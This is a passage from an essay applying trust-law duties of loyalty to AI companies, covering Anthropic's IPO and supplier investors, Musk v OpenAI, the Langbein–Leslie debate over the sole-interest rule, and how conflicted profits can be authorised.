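
**Revenue spent on the mission.** A museum may sell tickets, and its trustees owe nobody the money if they spend it on the museum. The same goes for an AI company that spends its revenue on safety research. The no-conflict rule still applies, because a company that depends on sales has a reason to prefer decisions that increase them. Mission spending is also hard to define. The same data centre can run safety experiments and serve paying customers, and it adds value to a business that shareholders own.

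**Surplus paid to shareholders.** This is the easiest case after insider trading. A dividend is money that the company made from its position and did not use for the beneficiary, and the prospect of paying one gives the company an interest opposed to its duty. The company would have to account for the profit even after paying it out. For now the question is mostly theoretical at Anthropic, whose investors gain through the share price instead of dividends. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) describes an October 2026 filing in which the company was still spending heavily and had $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure.

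**A rising share price.** Anthropic ended its first week on the stock market worth $1.6 trillion. The venture capital firms Menlo and Lightspeed each held a stake worth about $25 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). A 1% fall in the share price would cost each firm about $250 million.

Neither rule would take that gain from an outside investor who has made no promise to humanity. In *Regal*, the company's chairman found outside buyers for 500 shares but bought none himself. The House of Lords ordered him to pay nothing because he had made no profit of his own, though he had helped others to one. A director or senior employee who owns shares and helps decide on a release is in a different position, since she has a personal stake in the decision.

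Staff have to run a model to test it, so some internal use before release is unavoidable. The difficulty begins when the company uses the unreleased model for its own business, for instance to design its next product while rivals wait for access. This is like a trustee living rent-free in a house that the trust means to let. If the power over the model belongs to the stewardship, the no-profit rule covers the advantage the company gains, including any costs it saves. Early use can also create a conflict of interest, because a company that earns more by keeping a model to itself than by selling it has a reason to delay release and present the delay as caution.

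The objection about investors' money is at its most convincing here. If the company simply owns the model, it is using its own tool.

**Trading on inside knowledge.** An employee might learn that a coming model will do most of what a listed software firm's products do, and bet against the firm's shares. She would be like the racing-stable director in Lord Briggs's example, who bets using what he learned at work. A fund that uses a lab's confidential test results to pick start-ups has the same problem if its managers keep the gains.

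Delaware law already lets companies recover some profits of this kind. In *Brophy v Cities Service* (1949), a confidential secretary knew that his company was about to buy its own shares, and bought some first. The Court of Chancery let a claim for his profits go ahead even though the company had lost nothing. But the claim belonged to the company, so an AI company that recovered an employee's trading profits could keep the money. Humanity would receive it only if the company itself owed a duty to pass it on.

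### Suppliers that are also shareholders

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it also sold 313,253,007 shares privately to seven technology companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TSMC Partners. They paid about $26.0 billion. According to Anthropic, the price was $83 a share, the same as in the public offering.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), an account of Anthropic's prospectus, reports that five of the seven already sold the company chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom was also offering Anthropic financing to help pay equipment rent. Google's purchase of about $10 billion halved the $20 billion that Anthropic could still request from it under an earlier agreement. AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips, and the $2.5 billion AMD paid in November counted towards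 that total.

Some of the money that suppliers pay for shares will probably come back to them as payment for chips, but this circularity alone breaks neither rule. The suppliers are not fiduciaries for humanity and are free to act in their own interest. They paid the public price of $83, so any early gain they made on the shares also went to public investors who bought at that price. Their new shares are Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters, so the purchase gave them no say in choosing directors.

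Owning shares in a customer gives a supplier only a small reason not to overcharge it. Zinner puts Google's holding at 13.4% of Anthropic's stock. If Anthropic overpaid Google by $100 million for computing, Google would gain $100 million as the seller and lose roughly $13 million as a shareholder.

The no-conflict rule would apply if someone who approved the contracts for Anthropic had a personal stake in a supplier. That fiduciary would be on both sides of the deal, like the railway chairman who was also a partner in the firm selling the iron chairs. If the supplier also gave that person a commission or cheap shares, they would have to give those up too under the no-profit rule. Nothing in the announcement suggests that either happened, and Zinner stresses that the suppliers' contractual rights do not show that any of them has put pressure on Anthropic.

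The size of the bills would give a steward more to worry about. Anthropic had contracts committing it to pay $70.7 billion in the year after 30 September 2026 and roughly $900 billion in total over a much longer period, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. A company with those commitments needs its next model to sell, whoever owns its shares. The remaining AMD money, up to $2.5 billion, creates a smaller conflict of the same kind because it depends on Anthropic deploying more chips, and a decision to slow down could postpone it.

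### Three more months of tests

In a hypothetical case, a company worth $1.6 trillion has just finished a model that it expects to bring in $1 billion a month. Its safety staff ask for three more months to test whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. Waiting would cost $3 billion in sales. The share price might also fall 2%, cutting the company's value by $32 billion, if investors think a rival will release first. The chief executive, who owns shares, decides to release the model now.

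The company gains $3 billion in sales. It has broken the no-conflict rule, because it decided a question about public safety while it had a financial stake in the answer. If it keeps any profit from those sales for its shareholders, it has also broken the no-profit rule.

The chief executive has also broken the no-conflict rule by making the decision herself. If she got her shares through the job and later sells them at the higher price, the no-profit rule could reach her gain as well. A director who works for one of the big investors has a conflict even if she owns no shares, because her employer wants the release.

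Outside investors avoid most of the $32 billion loss and chip suppliers get their orders sooner, but neither group breaks either rule. An employee breaks both rules if she hears about the request and sells her shares before the market learns of a possible delay, even if the delay never happens.

Customers, who are part of humanity, also gain from an early release. If the model helps doctors find tumours, a three-month delay may lead to deaths. The chief executive could therefore be right to release it. Under the no-conflict rule, she still should not make that decision, because of her stake in it.

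Suppose the company runs the tests after release, they find nothing, and it argues that it would have launched three months later anyway and made almost as much. After *Rukhadze*, an English court would not accept that as a defence. The court would still have to decide whether the profit from the breach was three months of earnings or everything the model ever made, and Lord Briggs's "protean" account of causation offers little help. Undoing the transaction would not achieve much either, because although a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded or reverse an attack on a power grid.

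Under current company law, the safety and security exception would stop OpenAI Group's directors from counting the lost profit against the tests, but Anthropic's directors could weigh it.

### Musk v OpenAI

No court has worked through a decision like that one. Musk's lawsuit came closest, because it raised the question of whether the people running an AI charity must give up what they made from its business.

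Musk started with 26 claims. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She found some of the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but said it "remains a toss-up" whether they had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she let four claims against OpenAI go to trial, as MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) reported. The four claims were breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else), fraud and constructive fraud. Only the first two went to the jury. Microsoft faced a claim that it had aided the breach of trust.

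Musk changed what he was asking for three weeks before the trial. In January he had asked for between $65.50 billion and $109.43 billion from OpenAI and between $13.30 billion and $25.06 billion from Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026). His expert multiplied the value of the for-profit business by the nonprofit's share, and then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he attributed to Musk's contributions. As OpenAI (2026) pointed out in its reply, the nonprofit would have paid this money to Musk himself. If the charity had been betrayed, as Musk claimed, it should have received the money.

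In April Musk renounced any money for himself and asked the court to make Altman and Brockman give the charity all the equity and other financial benefits they had obtained from the for-profit operations, including profits from self-dealing. "Those proceeds belong to the charity, not to its faithless stewards," his lawyers wrote. This request followed the traditional form of the no-profit rule. Musk also asked the court to have the charity recover gains from Microsoft and other investors, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, enforce OpenAI's founding commitments and unwind the restructuring, which two attorneys general had reviewed.

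OpenAI objected that the court had already ruled that Musk could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf, and that his expert had not calculated any gains made by Altman or Brockman. These were good points, since a fiduciary's profits belong to the charity, not to a donor. Even so, the verdict arrived during a hearing on what the court should order if Musk won. Michigan Public put the possible payment to OpenAI's foundation at up to $150 billion.

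The outcome depended on a three-year time limit. OpenAI said Musk's 2024 suit came too late because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete, or he did not know about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on investors' profits. The judge had twice declined to settle this herself because it was a dispute of fact, according to the Daily Journal. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and she agreed, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for its finding. That finding also defeated the claim against Microsoft. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors never considered OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival business.

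Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). The judge had suggested that an appeal might be difficult to win (Fortune, 2026). Musk would have to overturn the finding that he sued too late before he could get a ruling on whether Altman and Brockman must give up their gains.

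## Sole interest or best interest: the dispute in trust law

American lawyers call the strict version of the duty of loyalty the sole-interest rule, because a trustee must act only in the beneficiary's interest. Under the no-further-inquiry rule that goes with it, a judge who finds a conflict refuses to hear evidence that the deal was a good one. Under the proposed alternative, the best-interest rule, the deal would stand if the trustee proved that it was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest.

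Both rules require the neighbour to put the grandson first. They differ when she has lent his money to her café, he sues, and she wants to show that the loan was good for him.

Langbein, who taught at Yale and had helped draft the Uniform Trust Code, argued for the best-interest rule in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (2005). Melanie Leslie of Cardozo School of Law replied with *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* in the William & Mary Law Review (2005). She also criticized his proposal in *Trusting Trustees* (2005), where she argued against treating a trustee's duties as optional contract terms.

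### Everyday conflicts

George Bogert wrote in his treatise on trusts that nobody can act fairly for both himself and a beneficiary in the same transaction. Langbein thinks this is plainly wrong, because people do it all the time. His dentist tells him that he needs a thousand-dollar gold crown, and then sells him the crown. Requiring one dentist to diagnose and another to treat would stop some fraud, but every patient would have to pay for two appointments. The law therefore lets dentists treat the patients they diagnose and punishes the dentists who cheat.

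Trust law already tolerates many conflicts of this kind. A man may leave his widow the income from his property for life and the capital to their children afterwards, and name a daughter as trustee. Whatever the daughter spends on her mother reduces her own inheritance. Courts assume that the father accepted this conflict, and they require the daughter to treat her mother and the children impartially. American courts also let trustees charge a reasonable fee, even though it comes out of the beneficiary's money, because few skilled people will do the work for nothing.

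Other fiduciaries have similar conflicts. A model American statute lets a close relative decide whether to end a patient's life support, even though the relative may be about to inherit. Another covers agents who manage someone's affairs under a power of attorney. Section 114(d) of that statute, quoted in JD Supra's *Sole Interest or Best Interest*, provides that an agent who acts carefully and in the person's best interest is not liable merely for benefiting too. The article treats this as weakening the fiduciary principle. Langbein welcomed the section when it was still a draft.

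He does accept that the law should ban some conflicts outright, such as an athlete betting on her own team's matches. He also accepts that many conflicts are easy to avoid. A trustee who wants to make money can invest in anything except the trust's property. This concession weakens his first premise, because the neighbour can easily avoid lending to her own café, whereas a parent cannot avoid dividing her time between her children and her job.

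Leslie objects mainly that trustees face very little market pressure. A dentist who sells unnecessary crowns may lose patients, and shareholders who distrust a company's directors can sell their shares. The grandson cannot sell his interest in the trust or move it to another trustee. Leslie gives the same answer to Langbein's comparison with company law, which no longer prohibits directors' conflicts outright.

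Langbein agrees that beneficiaries find it hard to leave, so he relies instead on the lawyers who draft trusts. These lawyers deal with the same trust companies year after year, and a company that treats beneficiaries badly risks losing the lawyers' recommendations. According to Langbein, Leslie fears that the lawyers would rather stay on good terms with the trust companies in the hope of getting work from them. The risk of losing recommendations could discourage gross abuse, but it would do little for a beneficiary whose trustee quietly charges too much.

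### Courts that can find the facts

Langbein's second argument is historical. English judges settled the sole-interest rule in the early nineteenth century, when the Court of Chancery, which dealt with trusts, was very bad at establishing facts. Lawyers had to write out their questions before hearing any answers. Witnesses answered once, in writing, and nobody could cross-examine them in court. Until 1813 the Lord Chancellor was the only judge, and he had many other duties.

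Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, said in 1803 that in most such cases no court was "equal to the examination and ascertainment of the truth". If judges could not tell honest deals from dishonest ones, it made sense to undo them all. Langbein calls the result "Bleak House law", after Dickens's novel about an endless Chancery suit. He thinks the old reason for refusing to inquire has gone, because judges in trust cases can now order the parties to produce documents and can watch witnesses under cross-examination.

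The history is convincing, but it does not solve the problem, because better trials only help beneficiaries who sue. Lord Briggs had all these modern procedures available in *Rukhadze*, and he still worried that beneficiaries would not dare to sue.

Judges may also struggle to establish why a trustee acted. Langbein replies that they can usually judge this from outward facts, such as whether the trust needed money for a tax bill. He adds that they already apply the best-interest test whenever a trustee asks in advance for permission to make a conflicted deal.

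That experience is useful, though the two situations differ somewhat. A trustee who asks for approval first has strong reason to be open, because the judge can refuse, while one who has already done the deal is defending money he already has.

### Records and disclosure

The judges who made the sole-interest rule also feared that a trustee could hide the evidence. Langbein doubts this reasoning, since the possibility that some trustees hide evidence is no reason to refuse to hear one who hid nothing. He also thinks the danger has shrunk, because modern banks record who approved a deal and why, and courts hold missing records against the trustee. The Uniform Trust Code also requires trustees to keep beneficiaries reasonably informed, which may mean telling them before an important sale of land or a family business.

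He concedes that record-keeping has improved less among amateurs, such as relatives and family friends. Leslie worries about professionals. In a 2006 article, she argued that beneficiaries would struggle to spot a bank's deals with its own affiliates in the complicated statements it sends them. If a bank puts trust money into a fund that its sister company runs and reports the fund's charges in a footnote on page 40, it has disclosed the conflict, but a widow living on the trust's income may never notice it.

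So disclosure does not fully answer the old fear. It works best for beneficiaries who can read accounts or pay an adviser to read them, but many trusts exist because the beneficiary cannot manage money.

### Good deals that the strict rule undoes

Langbein's fourth argument is that the rule also deters honest trustees from making deals that would help the beneficiary. Suppose a trust has to auction a Monet to pay taxes. Two collectors are willing to pay up to $8 million and $9 million, and the trustee would pay up to $10 million. The bidding would stop just above $8 million without the trustee, but if he bids, he wins at just above $9 million and the trust gets about $1 million more.

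A trustee would be unwise to bid for a Monet that the trust is selling, because if the painting later rose in value, the beneficiary could take it back or claim the profit on a resale. The usual defence of this result is that a trustee who wants to buy might discourage other bidders. Langbein finds it absurd to suppose that one trustee could deter the world's museums and dealers from bidding.

Langbein takes the danger more seriously at a country land auction, where an executor (the person who winds up a dead person's estate) has little reason to look for rival buyers if he wants the farm himself. The executor might also know that there is oil under the land. Langbein would therefore presume that the executor's purchase was improper, but let him prove otherwise.

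The executors in *In re Kilmer's Will*, a 1946 New York case, had to sell a commercial property to pay estate taxes. An investor named Cohen offered more than the appraised value. One of the executors, Ely, thought the Woolworth store chain would pay even more and asked the others to turn Cohen down. They agreed only after Ely promised to buy the property himself at Cohen's price if neither Cohen nor Woolworth bought it. Neither did, so Ely had to buy the property.

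Some of the beneficiaries sued years later, presumably because the property had gone up in value. The judge had no doubt that Ely had acted in good faith and paid a fair price. He undid the sale anyway, because a less honest executor might use it as a "blueprint".

Langbein is right that Ely's promise protected the estate at no cost. But it also gave Ely a reason not to try too hard with Woolworth. If he privately thought the property was worth more than Cohen had offered, he would do better if Woolworth said no. Nothing suggests that he held back, and under Langbein's rule he could have called witnesses from Woolworth to prove that he hadn't.

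*In re Will of Gleeson* (1955) concerned an Illinois farm. Mrs Gleeson died fifteen days before the planting season, and her will made Colbrook, her tenant of two years, the trustee. He renewed his own lease for another year because, he said, a good tenant would be hard to find at such short notice. He told two of the beneficiaries beforehand. The court accepted that he was honest and that the trust had lost nothing, but it gave the trust his profit from the crop.

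Langbein says the lesson for trustees is to let the land lie idle. That overstates the point, because Colbrook could have turned down the trusteeship and stayed on as tenant. Still, somebody had to farm the land that spring, and he seems to have been the obvious choice.

*Boardman* is Langbein's best-known example. He points out that the trust would have been worse off without the purchase. He argues that the law, which is supposed to prevent unjust enrichment, here gave the beneficiaries a gain that other people had made on their own property.

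He does not settle what "best interest" would mean in such a case. The trust gained from the purchase, but it might have been able to bargain for part of the profit in return for its inside information. Boardman keeps everything if the test is whether the trust came out ahead, but he might have to share if the test is whether the trust got the best terms available.

*Of Punctilios and Paybacks* (Boxx 2002) describes another case that Langbein could have added. In *Grynberg v Watt* (1983), two trustees entered a government lottery for a land lease, once for the trust and once each for themselves. The trust won, but the government rejected its entry because each applicant was allowed only one, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. Under a rule meant to protect the trust, the trustees would have had to hand over to it any lease they won for themselves. The court therefore treated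 their personal entries as extra entries by the trust, which lost the lease as a result.

Boxx's article also describes a case that shows why the rule exists. In *Pitts v Blackwell* (2001), an undertaker was one of two people managing an elderly Tennessee woman's affairs. They moved her prepaid funeral policy to his firm. When she died, his colleague arranged the most expensive funeral the firm had ever provided, which cost over $18,000 more than the policy paid. The appeal court let the undertaker recover his actual costs, up to a reasonable amount, but no profit. He would probably have lost under a best-interest rule too, but only after an argument about what a suitable funeral costs.

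### The reform Langbein proposes

Under the present rule, courts conclusively presume that a conflicted deal is improper. Langbein would let the trustee rebut that presumption. Under his rule, a trustee must administer the trust in the beneficiaries' best interest. If she does not act in their sole interest, the court presumes that she has not acted in their best interest, unless she shows that the transaction was "prudently undertaken in the best interest of the beneficiaries".

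Langbein would put the burden of proof on the trustee. She would have to show that a prudent trustee in her position would have thought the deal was good, and her own sincere belief would not be enough. The court would judge by what she could have known at the time, not by how the deal turned out. She would also have to disclose the important facts in advance. Langbein considers requiring especially strong proof, as American courts do when someone wants to correct a mistake in a will, but argues against it because the trustee can usually be questioned, whereas the person who made the will is dead.

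He would also make the trustee pay the reasonable legal costs of a beneficiary who challenged the deal, whoever won, if the trustee could sensibly have asked a court for permission first and did not. A settlor who preferred the old rule could write it into the trust.

Suppose the neighbour lends $50,000 of the grandson's money to her café at 7% interest, when an insured bank deposit would pay 4%. The loan earns the boy an extra $1,500 a year. Under the sole-interest rule he can simply demand the money back. The best-interest rule would let her defend the loan, but she would have to show that a prudent trustee would lend a child's school money to a small café. Unless the café offered very good security, she would probably lose.

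Langbein expects the change to cause few extra lawsuits and perhaps to prevent some, because beneficiaries would no longer gain by attacking harmless deals. As evidence, he notes that several legal systems have stopped rejecting wills over harmless signing mistakes, and that an Israeli judge reported this had reduced the number of disputes. The comparison is limited because a trustee may profit from a conflicted deal, while nobody makes money by signing a will incorrectly.

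Langbein still held this view fourteen years later. In Advisor Perspectives' *John Langbein Awarded the Frankel Fiduciary Prize* (2019), he called the strict rule "very harsh" and said that conflicts were very common in practice.

### What a mistaken defence would cost

Defenders of the strict rule say it is needed to deter disloyalty. Langbein cites Robert Cooter and Bradley Freedman's 1991 article *The Fiduciary Relationship*, which gives this as the reason for a complete ban. A trustee controls the property and knows more about it than the beneficiary does, so disloyalty can be profitable and hard to prove.

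Suppose a trustee can make a disloyal gain *G*, the chance of detection is *p*, and the only penalty is having to pay the money back. If nobody finds out, she keeps *G*. If somebody does, she ends up with nothing. Her expected gain is therefore

(1 − *p*)*G*.

This is above zero unless detection is certain. With a gain of 100 and a 40% chance of detection, it is 60.

Now let her defend the deal in court, and suppose that judges wrongly accept a disloyal trustee's defence with probability *q*. She keeps the money if nobody detects her, and also if somebody does but the judge believes her. Her expected gain becomes

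(1 − *p*(1 − *q*))*G*.

If judges make this mistake a quarter of the time, the result is 100 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.75), or 70, so the possibility of fooling a judge makes disloyalty more attractive by 10. (The second formula and all the numbers are illustrative and do not come from Cooter and Freedman.)

This example gives some support to both Langbein and his critics. In his argument about modern courts, Langbein is in effect claiming that *q* is now small. If judges were wrong only one time in twenty, the expected gain would be 62, barely more than 60. But a best-interest rule might also lower *p*, because some beneficiaries would not bother to investigate or sue if they might lose on the merits. If *p* fell from 40% to 30%, with *q* still at a quarter, the expected gain would be 77.5.

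The first formula also shows that repayment alone does not deter a purely selfish trustee, even under the strict rule. Langbein quotes the trust scholar Lionel Smith, who makes the same point that such a trustee knows he will not be caught every time. If only 40% of cases come to light, a court would have to take 250 for every 100 gained to remove the temptation. Real trustees also risk losing their fees, position and reputation, which may deter them more than repayment does.

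Neither formula includes the good deals that the strict rule prevents. If each would have brought the trust 30, and each extra disloyal deal costs it 100, the best-interest rule has to save at least four good deals for every disloyal one it encourages. Langbein's cases prove that courts have undone some good deals, but they cannot show how many trustees decided not to bid, or how many were tempted to cheat but didn't.

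Leslie thinks the duty of loyalty deters misconduct partly because trustees regard disloyalty as shameful. She argues that if they could profit whenever a deal was also good for the trust, the moral rule would lose much of its force and more trustees would take advantage, "at least at the margins". They would also be less sure what the law required.

Leslie may well be right that "don't" is easier to follow than "don't, unless you can justify it". But in *Trusting Trustees* she would still generally enforce a settlor's permission for a particular transaction, because the settlor can understand what they are agreeing to. This exception would have protected Ely if the will had allowed executors to buy property on those terms, though few people making a will would think to include that.

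### Professionals and amateurs

In her 2006 article, Leslie proposed keeping the no-further-inquiry rule for professional trustees but letting amateurs defend a conflicted deal by showing that they had acted in good faith. She thought that beneficiaries could detect an amateur's self-dealing more easily than a professional's, and that the strict rule could hardly deter amateurs who had never heard of it.

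This brings her close to Langbein, who expects amateurs to be the main users of his defence because a bank will usually get a court's permission before taking such a risk. Her test is more lenient towards amateurs than his. If the neighbour honestly but foolishly thought that her café was a safe investment, she would satisfy a test of good faith but not Langbein's test of prudence, though she could still be liable for carelessness.

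In *Distinguishing Trustees and Protecting Beneficiaries*, Boxx (2006) agreed that amateur and professional trustees differ but doubted that amateurs are easier to monitor. A brother who resents his sister may mislead her about the trust he runs for her, or tell her nothing. Even a well-meaning amateur may lack the time or skill to explain what he has done. Professionals, in her view, overwhelm beneficiaries with information they cannot understand.

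Leslie had cited cases in which courts excused amateur trustees. Boxx replied that the judges in those cases relied on existing exceptions, for example by finding that the settlor had implicitly allowed the conflict. She was not confident that every court would do the same, and cited a 1991 Maine case as a counterexample.

Langbein and Leslie also disagreed about the Uniform Trust Code. Antúnez (2006), in *Higher Standards for Professional Trustees?*, noted that some people considered the Code too protective of corporate trustees. Section 802 keeps the no-further-inquiry rule when a trustee deals directly with the trust. If the trust deals with someone connected to the trustee, such as a relative, the trustee may rebut the presumption against the deal. Langbein wanted to extend this approach to every conflict. Leslie objected that a modern bank mostly deals with trusts through its affiliates,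 so the exception would exempt the trustees who most needed the strict rule.

Boxx thought this gave the Code too little credit. Under the older law, a beneficiary first had to show that the trustee had a substantial interest in the deal. If the connection was too remote, the court asked only whether the terms were fair. Under the Code, as she reads it, the trustee has to show that the deal was in the trust's best interest even if the connection is remote. That test is harder to meet because a deal can be fair without being in the trust's best interest, as when a trustee sells the family house to her cousin at a fair price but the beneficiaries wanted to keep it.

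She also expected cautious professional trustees to dislike having to rebut a presumption almost as much as an outright ban. This is plausible for a single large sale, where the bank has a lot to lose in court, but less plausible for thousands of small transactions that nobody is likely to challenge.

Boxx suggested making it easier for beneficiaries to replace professional trustees, instead of holding those trustees to a stricter rule. Families often choose a bank for its services rather than for personal reasons, so another bank would usually do as well. Easier replacement would supply some of the market pressure that Leslie said was missing. It would also deter trustees in a way that repayment cannot, because a bank that lost the trust would lose years of fees. For amateur trustees, Boxx suggested that courts recognise more readily that a settlor who appoints someone with an interest in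 the trust has accepted the conflict.

Langbein and Leslie therefore disagree less than it first appears, since both would let Colbrook explain himself. Leslie has the better argument about large institutions, because such institutions can already ask a court for permission and their beneficiaries would struggle to notice what they have missed.

### Loyalty as a matter of motive

Lionel Smith and others think that both sides focus on the wrong thing. In *The Motive, Not the Deed* (2003), Smith argued that loyalty concerns a trustee's reasons for acting, and that a loyal trustee decides by asking what would be best for the beneficiary. He doubted that the strict rules exist because beneficiaries are vulnerable. Langbein quotes him as saying that a pedestrian on a crossing is extremely vulnerable to drivers, yet the law protects her only with ordinary negligence rules.

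Suppose two trustees each sell a piece of trust land for $500,000, the highest offer. The first accepts because it is the highest. The second has already decided to sell to her brother regardless of other offers, and his happens to be the highest. If she also advertises the land and keeps proper records, she can probably pass Langbein's test, since a prudent trustee would have made the same sale. On the motive account she is disloyal, even though the beneficiary loses nothing.

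Stephen Galoob and Ethan Leib developed a similar view in *Intentions, Compliance, and Fiduciary Obligations* (2014). They contrasted loyalty with keeping a promise. A person who promises to deliver a parcel on Friday keeps the promise by doing so, even if she had forgotten the promise and was going that way anyway. They argued that nobody can be loyal by accident, because loyalty requires the beneficiary's interests to shape how the fiduciary thinks about what to do.

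A court cannot see motives directly, and trustees may be wrong about their own. The second trustee might sincerely believe that she would have accepted a stranger's higher offer. A trustee with a personal stake cannot be sure why she is making a decision, so she should not be the one to make it. This justification for the strict rule does not depend on fear of fraud or on bad record-keeping. Langbein's historical arguments do not refute it, because better courts and fuller records have not made people better judges of their own motives.

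The motive account has trouble with pay, however. Professional trustees work for money, and nobody thinks that this alone makes them disloyal. A defender of the account has to separate a trustee's reason for taking the job from her reasons for the decisions she makes in it. That distinction is clear enough when the fee is fixed, but it is harder to draw when the fee grows with the size of the trust, because the trustee then earns less whenever she gives money to the beneficiary.

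If loyalty depends on motive, a trustee who makes an honest decision for the beneficiary's sake and happens to profit has not been disloyal, but she may still have to give up the money. Smith later treated the no-profit rule as determining who owns the gain, not as a punishment, a view close to Lord Briggs's in *Rukhadze*. A shop assistant who takes a customer's payment has done nothing wrong, but the money belongs to the shop. On this view, Boardman could have been entirely loyal and still have owed the trust his profit.

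## How a conflicted profit can be authorised

Boardman could have kept his profit if he had obtained informed consent before buying the shares. Trust law has three other ways to authorise a conflict: the trust deed can permit it, a court can approve it in advance, or a statute can exempt it. Langbein thinks these exceptions made the strict rule tolerable for two centuries. In his view, the rule now mainly affects people too unsophisticated to hire a lawyer, or who hire a bad one.

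Each route needs someone entitled to authorise the profit. That person is easy to identify in the grandson's case, but much harder to identify if the beneficiaries are all of humanity.

### Permission in the trust deed

If the grandmother writes into the deed that the neighbour may lend the money to her own café, the conflict alone does not make the loan a breach. Courts also infer permission when a settlor knowingly appoints a trustee who has a conflict. The grandmother was giving away her own money and could have given the boy less, or nothing, so she can also give it on terms that suit the neighbour.

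An AI company could make the same argument if it placed its model weights in trust for humanity but reserved the profits from selling access. The company would have given away only part of what it owned, and the trust deed would authorise it to keep the rest.

This kind of authorisation covers only what was the company's to give. The grandmother can let the neighbour take risks with the boy's fund, but not with another child's. Similarly, a company can reserve the income from its weights, but it cannot give itself permission to endanger other people's power grid for money.

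OpenAI's founding certificate counts against authorisation because it ruled out private gain. The Charter is more permissive about conflicts, but OpenAI published it in 2018, after Musk had stopped donating directly. A trustee cannot normally rewrite the deed after receiving the money.

### Consent of the beneficiaries

A beneficiary who gives informed consent to a conflicted deal cannot later sue over it. Langbein explains that if the trustee has a personal interest in the deal, it must also be fair and reasonable. So if the grandson is an adult when the neighbour asks for his consent, she has to show him the café's accounts and offer him fair terms.

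Consent binds only those who give it. The three Singapore brothers broke the no-conflict rule because some of the beneficiaries had not agreed. To get everyone's consent, an AI company would have to explain its finances and release plans to about eight billion people, and anyone who refused would keep their claim. Subscriptions don't provide this consent, because a customer agrees to pay for a service, not to let the seller profit from a duty owed to everyone. She also cannot agree to that for her neighbours.

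People not yet born cannot consent. The Uniform Trust Code sometimes lets parents consent for them, but only if the parents have no conflicting interest. People alive today would be poor representatives because they might get cheaper software and earlier cures from a hasty release while later generations bore much of the risk.

### Approval by a court

A trustee can describe a planned deal to a judge and ask for permission. The beneficiaries receive notice and can object, and the court can appoint someone to represent any who are children. The judge then decides whether the deal is in the beneficiaries' best interests.

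The executors of the painter Mark Rothko could have used this procedure, but their lawyers wrongly told them that the court would not hear such a request. They sold his paintings in deals that involved conflicts of interest. New York's highest court later approved damages that reflected the paintings' rise in value since the sales.

Court approval is the most workable of the four routes for an AI charity, because a judge can hear an attorney general on the public's behalf and does not need everyone's agreement. However, Langbein warns that court proceedings are public, slow and expensive. A decision about releasing a model may depend on a security flaw that should stay secret, and a company that releases several models a year could not wait for a hearing and an appeal each time. A court could more easily approve a standing arrangement, such as a pay formula or a rule that directors with shares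 do not vote on releases. Even then, a Delaware judge could not settle claims that people in Kenya might bring under Kenyan law.

### Exemption by statute

A bank that acts as trustee would break the strict rule by depositing the trust's cash with itself, since it would be borrowing from the trust. Many states passed laws to allow this. Nearly all of them also let a trustee put trust money into mutual funds run by its own corporate group, though the group then earns fees from the funds as well as from the trust. The bank must still act in the beneficiaries' best interest. If its funds are consistently worse and more expensive than a rival's, it breaches its duty by keeping the trust's money in them.

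Banks may have lobbied for these laws to help themselves. Langbein, who discloses that he had advised a large mutual fund organisation and helped draft the Uniform Trust Code's version, accepts that the industry promoted them. But he argues that it failed to stop other laws it would have disliked, and that "institutional trustees do not own state legislatures." Lobbying is therefore an incomplete explanation, but that doesn't show that beneficiaries had much say.

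A legislature can bind people who have not individually agreed, which makes it a more plausible representative of the public than a company's customers. But it represents only its own voters. Delaware has about a million residents, yet its statutes govern both OpenAI and Anthropic. Congress represents far more people, but still only about 4% of the world's population. A treaty could cover more of humanity, but some of the governments signing it would be ones their own people never chose.

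### The public's representative

Charities have the same problem on a smaller scale, and the law solves it by letting an attorney general act for the public. Langbein notes that a charity trustee who gets the attorney general's approval for a conflicted deal has "practical immunity", because usually nobody else can sue. He compares the attorney general to a judge who approves a deal in advance, or to company directors who have no stake in it.

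Immunity is different from consent. If the grandson agrees to the café loan as an adult, the neighbour has done nothing wrong. If he is still a child and his guardian decides not to sue, the breach remains, and a new guardian may decide to sue.

OpenAI sought this kind of approval for its October 2025 restructuring. It had first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but according to the Delaware Department of Justice, it dropped that plan after "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. Jennings spent more than a year on her review and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to advise her. She issued a "Statement of No Objection" on 28 October, a day after the date of Bonta's agreement with OpenAI. The restructuring replaced capped returns for investors with ordinary shares, so the officials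 were allowing a great deal of private profit.

They obtained a lot in return. The nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint the for-profit company's directors and can remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission or sell control of the business. It must also give the nonprofit, without charge, the research, models and staff time it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about how much the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

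The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a release even if the model has passed OpenAI's risk thresholds. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but cannot sit on the board. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors also had to be off the company's board.

Under its agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain major changes, including a change of control. Senior managers must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and the company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

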